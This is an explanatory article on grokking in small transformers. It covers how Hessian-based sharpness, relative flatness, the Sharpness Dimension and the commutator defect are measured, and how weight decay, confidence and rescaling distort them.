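# Loss-landscape curvature, metastable states and sudden generalisation in neural networks

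## Sudden generalisation and the idea of escape from a bad region

Grokking is generalisation that happens abruptly, long after a neural network has fitted its training data. For most of training, the network gets nearly every training example right but does little better than guessing on examples it was not trained on. Then, over a comparatively short period, it starts getting those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking* and described it in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic.

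According to one family of geometric explanations, training gets stuck in a bad region of the space of possible weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the network generalises once it escapes. The region might be bad because its sides are steep or because a barrier closes it off. Researchers can test this idea by measuring curvature while a network trains, and several groups have tested parts of it.

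### The standard experiment

The usual task is addition modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers and 97 possible answers (Manir and Rupa, 2026, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*), so random guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. Experimenters commonly train the network on a random half of the pairs and test it on the rest. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 12 comes after 11. The network has to fill in the blanks of a half-empty table, which Power and colleagues liken to solving a Sudoku.

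The network is a small transformer, the design that also underlies large language models. Power and colleagues used two layers and roughly 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a similar network with about 290,000 weights. That network had memorised its 4,704 training pairs by step 500, but its test accuracy reached 90% only at about step 2,900, averaged over three runs.

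The delay can be far longer. In the best-known plot of grokking, from the 2022 paper, a network learns division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-back pairs took nearly a million to catch up and barely moved before step 100,000. Power and colleagues chose the settings for that run to show how late generalisation can begin. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another of their tasks, combining permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50% when the training share was only 25 to 30%. With plentiful data the delay mostly disappears. It also varies by chance. Manir and Rupa trained five transformers on a fifth of the addition pairs, changing only the random seed, and the delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps.

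### What one training step does

The training loss measures how badly the network does on its training examples. In these experiments it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average over examples of minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network that assigns equal probability to 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57, and one that is always certain and right has a loss of zero. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it only counts how often the right answer ranks first. A network with perfect training accuracy can therefore still reduce its loss considerably by becoming more confident. Test accuracy is the same count on the held-back pairs, which are not used in training and which some papers call validation pairs.

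The gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. Computing the gradient on all examples is often wasteful, so training usually uses a mini-batch, a random sample of between 10 and 1,000 examples according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. The standard grokking experiment uses 512. Successive mini-batches give slightly different gradients, which adds noise to the path the weights take. With 4,704 training pairs, about nine steps cover the data once, so Xu's network had memorised all the pairs within about 54 passes and needed over 300 to generalise.

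Most of the transformer experiments use an update rule called AdamW. Its parent, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and divides the former by the square root of the latter. A weight whose gradients are consistently tiny can then still move about as far as one whose gradients are large. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, added weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights, as a separate term outside that division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the whole update out, in essence, as

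θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · θ

where θ is a weight, η the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The last term, weight decay, is large in the standard set-up. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it removes a thousandth of every weight at every step. Over the 2,400 steps between memorisation and generalisation in Xu's runs, decay acting alone would cut a weight to about 9% of its starting size. The *Guide* gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models; at the same learning rate, that would leave 79%. Weight decay therefore pulls the weights strongly towards zero throughout the delay, whatever the loss landscape looks like. Because shrinking the weights can itself change the curvature around them, any explanation of grokking by curvature has to account for weight decay too.

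Sudden generalisation can occur without weight decay, as in the famous million-step run, which used plain Adam. But Manir and Rupa found weight decay to be the dominant control in their experiments, with a fairly narrow useful range. With too little or too much, the network did not generalise within the steps allowed.

### A landscape with one weight

The loss landscape is the training loss plotted as a height above every possible setting of the network's weights. With a single weight, it is a curve with hills and valleys. The real landscape has a horizontal direction for each of several hundred thousand weights. The gradient is the slope of the curve, and curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the weight moves. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss rises by about half the curvature times the square of the distance from the bottom. Moving the weight 0.1 from the bottom therefore adds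 about 0.5 to the loss in a sharp valley with a curvature of 100, but only 0.005 in a flat valley with a curvature of 1. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and the usual measure of sharpness is the largest of these.

Now suppose the curve has two valleys separated by a hill, a narrow one on the left and a wide one on the right. The training loss is close to zero at the bottom of both, but the test loss is low only on the right. A network at the bottom of the left valley has fitted its training data but fails on new cases. The slope there is zero, so the gradient does not push the network towards the better valley.

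Real networks show something like this. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) plots the loss along a line through weight space from the starting weights to the grokked ones, and finds two minima of the training loss, only one of which is also a minimum of the validation loss. *Omnigrok* (2022) had already traced grokking to a mismatch between the training and test landscapes. In that account, however, the overall size of the weights separates good solutions from bad ones, and the explanation does not involve a barrier in the loss.

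The one-weight picture is misleading about escape because, on a line, the only way from the left valley to the right is over the hill. With hundreds of thousands of directions, there may be a way round, and a low point on one slice need not be a trap. Sharpness also doesn't determine whether a region is enclosed. A narrow ravine can slope gently down into a wider region, and a broad, flat basin can have a rim on every side.

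### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The escape idea bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Before it generalises, the network sits in a region of the loss landscape that is sharp or walled off.
2. Measurements of curvature can reveal the coming change before test accuracy moves.
3. Leaving that region is what causes the network to generalise.

The idea that grokking involves escape from a bad region goes back to an appendix of the 2022 paper. Power and colleagues trained a set of networks on the permutation task from different random starts, stopped when about half had reached high validation accuracy, and measured the sharpness of each. Sharper networks tended to generalise worse, with a rank correlation of −0.795. They took this as a hint that grokking may happen only after the weights reach flatter regions, and called for further tests. Because they compared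 the networks only after training had stopped, the result cannot show whether any network reached a flatter region before it generalised.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) is the plainest statement of the view that a barrier encloses the bad region. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that a network can get stuck in a metastable state, a local minimum that is not the best one, until mini-batch noise happens to carry it over the barrier. Their main demonstration uses small linear networks, in which they can calculate where the barriers are. Xu also describes a "metastable regime", but uses the term more loosely for a period when the weights move almost entirely within a few directions while curvature builds up in the others. Xu's measurements do not locate a barrier like the ones Ersoy and Wiesner calculate.

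Published results seem to disagree on whether curvature gives early warning of grokking. Xu measured the commutator defect, which tracks how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, and found that it rose 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90% in all twelve runs that grokked. A follow-up on two language-like tasks, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), presents the defect as a general early-warning signal. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tracked relative flatness, which weights the curvature of one layer by that layer's weights. They report that it improves together with generalisation and "never before". Both results can be right, since the two quantities respond to different things. In that case, the claim that curvature gives advance warning is too general to be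 true or false unless it specifies the quantity.

Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves that nobody can, in general, infer the timing of generalisation from the training dynamics alone. The timing also depends on the new cases, since the same training run can generalise to one set of them and fail on another. A warning computed only from training data therefore has to rely on regularities of the particular task.

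The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because a change in curvature could reliably precede generalisation without causing it. Weight decay could cause both, changing the curvature as it shrinks the weights and separately favouring the general rule over the memorised table. Distinguishing these explanations requires interventions. Han and colleagues penalised flat solutions, found that generalisation came later, and concluded that flatness is potentially necessary. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, instead used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks out flat regions. SAM alone produced much flatter networks that continued to memorise. Combined with weight decay, it brought generalisation up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data. These results are evidence against the view that flatness is enough, but less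 so against the view that it helps.

### Why a warning would be worth having

Training loss, the quantity people normally watch, is close to useless as a guide in grokking. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a window of 7,500 updates chosen in advance. During that window, the training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks got every training pair right, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. Learning can continue at a level loss without their particular update rule, but the rule makes such a stretch easier to produce because it moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient.

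The same networks were changing internally well before their test accuracy recovered. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only training pairs, and it reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes the part of the network that computes the general rule as growing gradually during the plateau. Some of the suddenness may come from the choice of measure. An answer counts towards accuracy only once it scores higher than all the others, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that measures with a threshold can create apparent jumps. If the underlying change is gradual, it could be detected before accuracy rises.

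With a detector, an experimenter would know whether to keep training. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) mentions both stopping too soon and training longer than necessary. The larger reason for wanting a detector is safety. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) notes that AI laboratories would like to learn of a model's new abilities before they appear, and criticises earlier work on warning signs for never scoring them as forecasts. Scoring them this way would mean reporting how far ahead the warning comes and how often it occurs in runs where the ability never appears.

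Howe tested an early-warning signal on 30 two-layer transformers learning to continue patterns from earlier in a text. The formation of a simpler internal component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run, while the best rule based on training loss gave 50. In an artificial language designed to trigger false alarms, the signal appeared in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, and Howe had to combine it with a second signal to prevent this. These forecasts use known parts of the mechanism and no curvature, so whether curvature would predict as well is still unknown, but they provide a benchmark for it.

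### Where the subject stands in 2026

Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for grokking. Amir lists accounts based on weight decay and weight size, the formation of circuits, phase transitions, the optimiser's behaviour, and different parts of the network learning at different speeds. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) adds another, in which the delay is the time training takes to find the right few directions in weight space. This account holds for every group-arithmetic task tested in the paper, but whether it extends to natural data is an open question. These explanations may not all conflict. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar, and Ersoy and Wiesner allow that "grokking" may cover several distinct mechanisms that look alike.

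The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Ersoy and Wiesner's main network has 170 weights, and the largest of Xu's has about 1.5 million. *Omnigrok* produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, using a somewhat non-standard set-up, but the effect was usually weaker than in arithmetic. Han and colleagues worked with larger image classifiers and pretrained language models, which do not normally grok, and had to create the delay in generalisation by penalising flatness.

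## What the Hessian measures, and what else changes it

With one weight, a valley has a single curvature. With n weights there are n² second derivatives, because the slope along each weight can change when any other weight moves. The Hessian is the table of all of them. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian at the current weights, a small move δ changes the loss by about

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so only the second term is left.

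Two weights are enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its only training example is the input 1 with the answer 1. With squared error the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, which is zero wherever ab = 1. At any such point the Hessian is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 1. The curvature is 2 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. These directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues. A zero eigenvalue means only that the loss is flat to second order. Here the loss still rises along that direction, as the fourth power of the distance.

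A network with n weights has n perpendicular directions of this kind. The largest eigenvalue λ describes the worst case, since moving a distance r from a minimum raises the loss by at most about ½λr². The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries. Nudging every weight at random with standard deviation σ raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace. Hessians with the same trace can have very different largest eigenvalues. For example, one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 zeros give the same trace as a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1, but the largest eigenvalue is a thousand times bigger.

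### Measuring curvature without building the matrix

For Xu's transformer, with about 290,000 weights, the full Hessian would have 84 billion entries and fill some 336 gigabytes. Researchers avoid building it by computing Hessian-vector products instead. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in direction v. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute gradients, gives Hv exactly in a small multiple of the time one gradient takes, and it requires storing only a few vectors of length n.

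Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H reveals H's largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, multiplying (1, 0) by H gives (1, 1), and multiplying again gives (2, 2). Each further product doubles the vector, so the largest eigenvalue is 2. Lanczos iteration speeds this up by using all the intermediate vectors instead of just the last one. It builds a small matrix from them, and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of that matrix soon come close to those of H. Harwani used 50 Lanczos steps on transformers with about 227,000 and 427,000 weights.

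Hutchinson's method is the usual way to estimate the trace. It fills a vector z with +1s and −1s at random and computes zᵀHz. The off-diagonal entries are multiplied by random signs and cancel on average, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example, z = (1, 1) gives 4 and z = (1, −1) gives 0, and their average is the correct trace, 2. The estimate from a single z can be very inaccurate, so the method averages many.

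Computing every eigenvalue is much harder. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) did this exactly for a network of 12,960 weights. The memory required grows with the square of the number of weights, and the time with the cube. For a network of 278,800 weights, they therefore estimated the distribution of eigenvalues by combining random probes with short Lanczos runs, each on a different mini-batch. Using mini-batches matters when comparing papers, because the largest eigenvalue on a mini-batch is, on average, at least as large as on the full training set.

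### Rescaling

The two-weight network also has a minimum at a = 10, b = 0.1. The product is still 1, so the network gives the same output as before for every input and generalises equally well. But the Hessian's diagonal entries are now 0.01 and 100, and its largest eigenvalue has risen from 2 to 100.01.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that this holds generally for networks built from rectifiers, units that pass positive signals on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying the weights into such a layer by α and dividing the weights out of it by α doesn't change what the network computes. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue is as large as one likes, and in deep networks many eigenvalues can grow at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region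 doesn't help, since in these networks that volume is infinite for every minimum. The weights in a transformer's attention layers can be changed in a similar way without affecting the output, because the attention scores depend on a product of two weight matrices. Other changes of coordinates have the same effect. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) reports networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, whose Hessian trace changed while their generalisation did not.

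Training with weight decay exploits this freedom. Suppose the two-weight network starts at a = 10, b = 0.1, and each step removes a thousandth of each weight while the gradient keeps ab at 1. Decay subtracts much more from the large weight than from the small one, so the pair moves along the valley floor towards a = b = 1. After 2,400 steps, the average delay in Xu's runs, the largest eigenvalue has fallen from 100 to about 2.2. A plot of sharpness would show this large drop even though the network learned nothing during it.

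### Confidence

The logistic loss is the two-answer version of cross-entropy. If the network assigns probability p to the right answer, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Multiplying the last layer's weights by about 3.1 is enough to raise p from 0.9 to 0.999. This leaves every answer the same but reduces the last layer's curvature by a factor of 90.

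In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness typically fell at the end of training with cross-entropy, but not with squared error. They traced the fall to the growing margin between the network's score for the correct class and its scores for the others. This is a particular problem in grokking, because confidence can keep growing long after memorisation. Sharpness can then drift downwards throughout the delay before generalisation, for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

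### The size of the weights

Many networks normalise the output of a layer, dividing it by its overall size. Rescaling the weights feeding into that layer then changes the curvature of the loss but not the loss itself. Halving all those weights quadruples the curvature, because a nudge of a given size is then twice as large relative to them and raises the loss four times as much. Dinh and colleagues made the corresponding argument for weight normalisation, a related technique, and concluded that every minimum has equivalents as sharp or as flat as one likes.

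Weight decay therefore pushes sharpness up here. Shrinking the weights to 9% of their size, as decay alone would during the delay in Xu's runs, multiplies the curvature by about 120. The real rise would be smaller, because gradient steps make normalised weights larger again. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues more broadly that shrinking the weights should raise Hessian-based sharpness. In the two-weight example, however, weight decay lowered it. Whether weight decay raises or lowers sharpness depends on the architecture and on how unbalanced the layers are, so neither is a safe assumption.

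### The learning rate

In a valley with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so each step moves the weights across the valley and a little closer to the bottom. If η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each step moves them further away. Gradient descent therefore diverges in the valley when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

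Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary networks train at this limit, a regime called the edge of stability. Sharpness tends to rise while it is below 2/η. When it reaches 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the sharpest direction. Sharpness then hovers at or just above 2/η, and the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. At a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness settled near 200. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and sharpness immediately began climbing to the new limit. When they approximated infinitely small steps, the sharpness of an image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

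The learning rate can therefore determine the measured sharpness. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.1 puts the limit at 20, so gradient descent could settle at a = b = 1 but not at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the two networks give identical outputs. In a real network, changing the learning rate also leads to a different solution, which may generalise better or worse. A correlation between sharpness and generalisation across learning rates could therefore come from the learning rate itself. Cohen and colleagues say they do not claim any connection between their measure and generalisation.

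It is unclear how far this applies to grokking, because their result is for gradient descent on the full training set. With mini-batches, sharpness doesn't level off at any fixed value, though learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it. AdamW rescales the step for each weight, so the limit of 2/η doesn't apply directly. Harwani's networks, for example, used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, for which 2/η would be 2,000. With weight decay, on addition modulo 113, final sharpness averaged 0.05 in the one-layer transformers and about 59,000 in the two-layer ones.

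Class balance is a fifth factor. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) showed that with squared error, sharpness depends directly on the share of training examples in the largest class. This is not a problem in modular addition, where each answer occurs equally often in the full table.

### Repairs, and what they leave uncorrected

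Most proposed repairs multiply curvature by the size of the weights, so that a change in one cancels a change in the other. Relative flatness, the measure that Han and colleagues tracked, does this for a single layer. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the rows of the layer's weight matrix, and Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for rows s and t, it is

κ = Σₛ,ₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · Tr(Hₛₜ)

For a layer with one weight, relative flatness is the weight squared times its curvature. In the two-weight example, the layer containing b has relative flatness b² · a², which is 1 at both minima. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows the same cancellation for a closely related measure. Rotating the features also leaves relative flatness unchanged.

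Adaptive sharpness extends the idea to every weight. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two corresponding weights. Both minima in the example then have the same matrix, all ones, whose largest eigenvalue is 2.

Harwani's norm-scaled sharpness instead divides the largest eigenvalue by the squared norm of all the weights. This works in the two-weight example only because the eigenvalue and the squared norm are equal there. It fails with three weights in a row, where the minima (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 0.01) score 1 and 50. For normalised weights, the division makes the measure depend even more on the scale of the weights, because the eigenvalue already rises as the norm falls.

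The table compares the measures. The confidence column uses a single weight with an input of 1 and the logistic loss.

| Measure | a = b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 | Halving normalised weights | Confidence 0.9 → 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | × 4 | 0.09 → 0.001 |
| Relative flatness (layer b) | 1 | 1 | no change | 0.43 → 0.05 |
| Adaptive largest eigenvalue | 2 | 2 | no change | 0.43 → 0.05 |
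| Largest eigenvalue ÷ squared norm | 1 | 1 | × 16 | 0.019 → 0.00002 |

None of these measures corrects for confidence. Relative flatness and adaptive sharpness reduce its effect from ninety-fold to ninefold, but above about 92% confidence they still fall as confidence rises, even when the network's answers stay the same. Harwani makes this objection to relative flatness. It matters for grokking, where a sudden drop in the measure may partly reflect a change in confidence.

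Each repair has other limitations. Relative flatness covers only one layer, and Han and colleagues note that it predicts generalisation only if the training features are representative of the data as a whole. Cheng and colleagues point out that rescaling is one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread, regardless of their overall size. Multiplying the whole Hessian by a constant therefore does not affect the measure, but rescaling one layer against another can.

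The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which networks are flatter. Harwani compared one-layer transformers trained with and without weight decay on addition modulo 113. Those with weight decay generalised perfectly, while those without got about 31% of held-out pairs right. The generalising networks were flatter by relative flatness, averaging 9 against 48, but about 26 times sharper by the largest eigenvalue. The values vary widely between seeds, but the same reversal appears modulo 97. In two-layer transformers, the networks with weight decay are sharper by both measures. Without weight decay, nothing restrains the growth of the output scores, and the resulting confidence is a likely reason for the tiny eigenvalues.

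In a single grokking run, the learning rate and architecture usually stay the same, which removes some of these problems. But weight norm, balance between layers and confidence keep changing, so a plot of sharpness against time is hard to interpret without plots of those quantities.

### The long argument over sharp minima

The belief that flat minima generalise better is older than grokking. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays nearly constant. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 in a paper on training with large batches. Their measure was the highest loss within a small neighbourhood, which is close to what SAM is designed to lower. Dinh and colleagues show that, for a small radius ε, this measure is roughly λε²/2 divided by one plus the loss, so it has the same problems as the largest eigenvalue.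 Dinh and colleagues accepted that the minima reached by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalise well, but objected to using flatness as the explanation.

Better measures of sharpness have not settled how it relates to generalisation. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on modern networks and found that it tracked training settings such as the learning rate more closely than generalisation. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which Jiang and colleagues compared over 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. Two measures that combined sharpness with weight norm scored only 0.360 and 0.398 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the ranking by generalisation.

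Cheng and colleagues suspected that combining sharpness and complexity into one number had discarded information. They paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity and kept the two numbers separate. Whenever one network was both flatter and simpler than another, they checked whether it also had the smaller gap between test and training loss. The contradiction rate is the share of these cases in which it did not, and would be about 50% if the measures carried no information about the gap.

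The size of the neighbourhood mattered greatly. For ResNet18 image classifiers without batch normalisation, pairing weight norm with the ordinary adaptive trace gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%. Replacing the trace with the rise in loss after random changes to each weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size, lowered the rate to 3.4%. Switching between trace and largest eigenvalue usually made much less difference. The effect of neighbourhood size is a difficulty for grokking research, which mostly relies on curvature at a point.

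The best measure of complexity was the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of examples. Even the ordinary adaptive trace, when paired with this measure, had a contradiction rate of only 4.1% on the same networks. Since larger scores mean more confident answers, local curvature may become informative once confidence is taken into account. But the pairing alone doesn't show how much each measure contributes, and the approach sometimes fails. For one family of wide networks without batch normalisation, the best of the sixteen pairs still had a contradiction rate of 27.7%.

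How well sharpness predicts generalisation also depends on which networks are compared. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), sharpness tracked the generalisation gap when the batch size varied, but not when the optimiser did. Across 20 seeds of one image classifier, there was no correlation. That last result is weak evidence, because the seeds' test errors varied by less than one would expect from the choice of test images alone. The strong correlation in the 2022 grokking paper came from a mix of networks that had and had not generalised. Sharpness may distinguish memorising from generalising networks on a given task and still be useless for ranking networks that generalise about equally well.

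### The Sharpness Dimension

Tuci and colleagues propose replacing the largest eigenvalue with the Sharpness Dimension, which depends on the whole spectrum. With a constant learning rate and random mini-batches, the weights keep moving over a bounded set, and the Sharpness Dimension estimates how many dimensions that set effectively has.

One step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue α by |1 − ηα|. A factor above 1 pushes nearby paths apart and a factor below 1 draws them together. The calculation takes the logarithms of these factors, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up until the next one would make the total negative. The dimension is the number of terms added so far, plus the total divided by the size of the next term. (The formal definition uses the largest value of each logarithm over the whole set, averaged over the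 choice of mini-batches.)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and eigenvalues of 22, 5 and 2, the factors are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their logarithms, sorted from largest to smallest, are 0.182, −0.223 and −0.693. The first two add up to less than zero, so only the first counts in full, and the dimension is 1 + 0.182/0.223, or about 1.8. A perfectly flat direction has a factor of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so it can add a whole dimension without lowering the sum. Real networks have a great many nearly flat directions.

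Tuci and colleagues prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows with the square root of this dimension divided by the number of training examples. The proof assumes, among other things, a bounded loss and training dynamics that behave similarly across the whole set. In tests on small image classifiers, with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the dimension correlated with the gap better than the alternatives. They also tested GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained with AdamW. There, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, so sharper networks tended to generalise better. The dimension's correlations were more consistently positive. But the factor |1 − ηα| describes plain gradient descent, and the theory does not yet cover optimisers like AdamW.

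They also tracked the dimension through grokking, training small networks without attention on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. In the clearest run, with a three-layer network, the dimension rose while test accuracy was increasing slowly, dropped sharply as accuracy jumped, and rose again once accuracy reached 100%. The other measures declined throughout. Two of the other three runs in that set also showed a sharp change around the transition.

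A dip that coincides with the jump is more specific to grokking than a steady decline, which weight decay or growing confidence could produce alone. Tuci and colleagues describe the two changes as simultaneous, so the dip is not an early warning, although a lead of less than 200 passes through the data would be hard to see with 100 checkpoints spread over 20,000 passes. The dimension also rises afterwards, which makes it harder to treat a low dimension as a sign that a network has generalised. This rise is consistent with the bound, because an upper limit on the gap can increase while the gap itself stays small. Changes in weight norm and confidence also affect the dimension, because it is calculated from the ordinary Hessian.

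## The commutator defect, and what it responds to

Most of the evidence that curvature gives early warning of grokking comes from the commutator defect, which doesn't use the Hessian directly. Xu presents it as a local probe of curvature, reasoning that the order of two gradient steps would make no difference in a flat landscape.

To measure it, one starts from the current weights θ₀ and draws two random mini-batches, A and B, from the training set. A step on A followed by a step on B leads to an end point θ_AB. Going back to θ₀ and taking the steps in the opposite order leads to θ_BA. The defect is the distance between the end points, divided by the product of the two step lengths at θ₀:

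D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the probe's step size, which Xu fixes at 0.001 regardless of the training run's learning rate. Training then resumes from θ₀, unaffected by the probe.

One measurement takes four forward-backward passes: A and B at θ₀, B after a step on A, and A after a step on B. The result varies with the batches, so Xu takes the median over several fresh pairs, nine in the main paper. In the follow-up on language-like tasks, Xu used five pairs every 100 to 500 training steps, which adds between 4% and 20% to the training compute if the probe's batches are as large as the training batches. Defect onset is the first step at which the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value, which is the median of the first three measurements. The floor of 20 prevents false alarms when the early value is close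 to zero.

### What the formula contains

Because the Hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes, a step on A changes the gradient on B from g_B to about g_B − η H_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. The two end points are

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

Everything except the last terms cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the η² then cancels against the step lengths:

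D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖)

The vector in the numerator is the Lie bracket of the two downhill directions, a standard measure of how far two flows fail to commute. Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* that if the Hessians change smoothly, the error in the approximation for θ_AB − θ_BA is at most a constant times η³. The defect therefore hardly depends on η when the steps are small enough.

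The defect depends strongly on the gradients, which appear once in each term of the numerator and twice in the denominator. If both gradients halve while the Hessians stay the same, the defect doubles. Multiplying the whole loss by ten makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian ten times larger but doesn't change the defect. The defect is therefore closer to a curvature divided by a gradient than to a curvature.

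A special case separates the ingredients. Suppose both batches have the same curvature c in every direction, and gradients of the same length G with cosine similarity s (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). Then

D = c · √(2(1 − s)) / G

The middle factor is the disagreement between the batches. It only about doubles, from 0.63 to 1.34, when s falls from 0.8 to 0.1. G can change far more, falling by orders of magnitude once a network has fitted its training data.

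The defect D is at most 2λ/G, where G is the gradient length and λ is the largest absolute curvature in either batch's Hessian. A defect of 20 therefore requires a curvature of at least 10 when the gradients have length 1, but only 0.1 when they have length 0.01. The defect gives no useful lower bound on the curvature unless the gradient length is also known.

### A valley whose curvature never changes

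Take a single weight θ and two batches whose losses are parabolas with the same curvature c. The loss on A has its minimum at −0.01 and the loss on B at 0.01. The gradients are c(θ + 0.01) and c(θ − 0.01), and the defect is

D = 0.02c² / (c² · |θ² − 0.0001|) = 0.02 / |θ² − 0.0001|

The curvature has dropped out completely. The formula is exact here, because parabolas have no higher-order terms.

| Weight θ | Curvature | Distance between end points | Defect |
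|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.02 η²c² | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | c | 0.02 η²c² | 2.02 |
| 0.03 | c | 0.02 η²c² | 25 |
| 0 | c | 0.02 η²c² | 200 |

As the weight moves from 1 to 0.1, the defect rises about a hundredfold, although the curvature and the distance between the end points stay the same. By the time the weight reaches 0.03, the defect has passed both of Xu's thresholds, so the rule would record an onset. Yet the weight has only approached the bottom of an ordinary valley, as happens whenever a network fits its training data.

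Batch size also affects the defect, in a direction that depends on θ. Larger batches differ less from one another, so the two minima are closer together. With minima at ±0.005, the defect halves to 0.01 at θ = 1 but doubles to 400 at θ = 0.

A flat landscape implies a defect of zero, as Xu points out, but the defect can also be zero in a very sharp place. If A and B are the same batch, the order of the steps makes no difference, however steep the valley. The order also makes no difference if the two losses are parabolas in a single weight, with different curvatures but a shared minimum.

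Shrinking gradients could explain some of Xu's observations. An earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), trained networks to add up marked numbers in a longer sequence. The training loss had levelled off by about step 5,000, but the defect kept growing, with spikes of 100 to 175. Xu took this as a sign that order-dependence is a lasting feature of training, but a gradient that kept shrinking after the loss curve looked flat could produce the same pattern.

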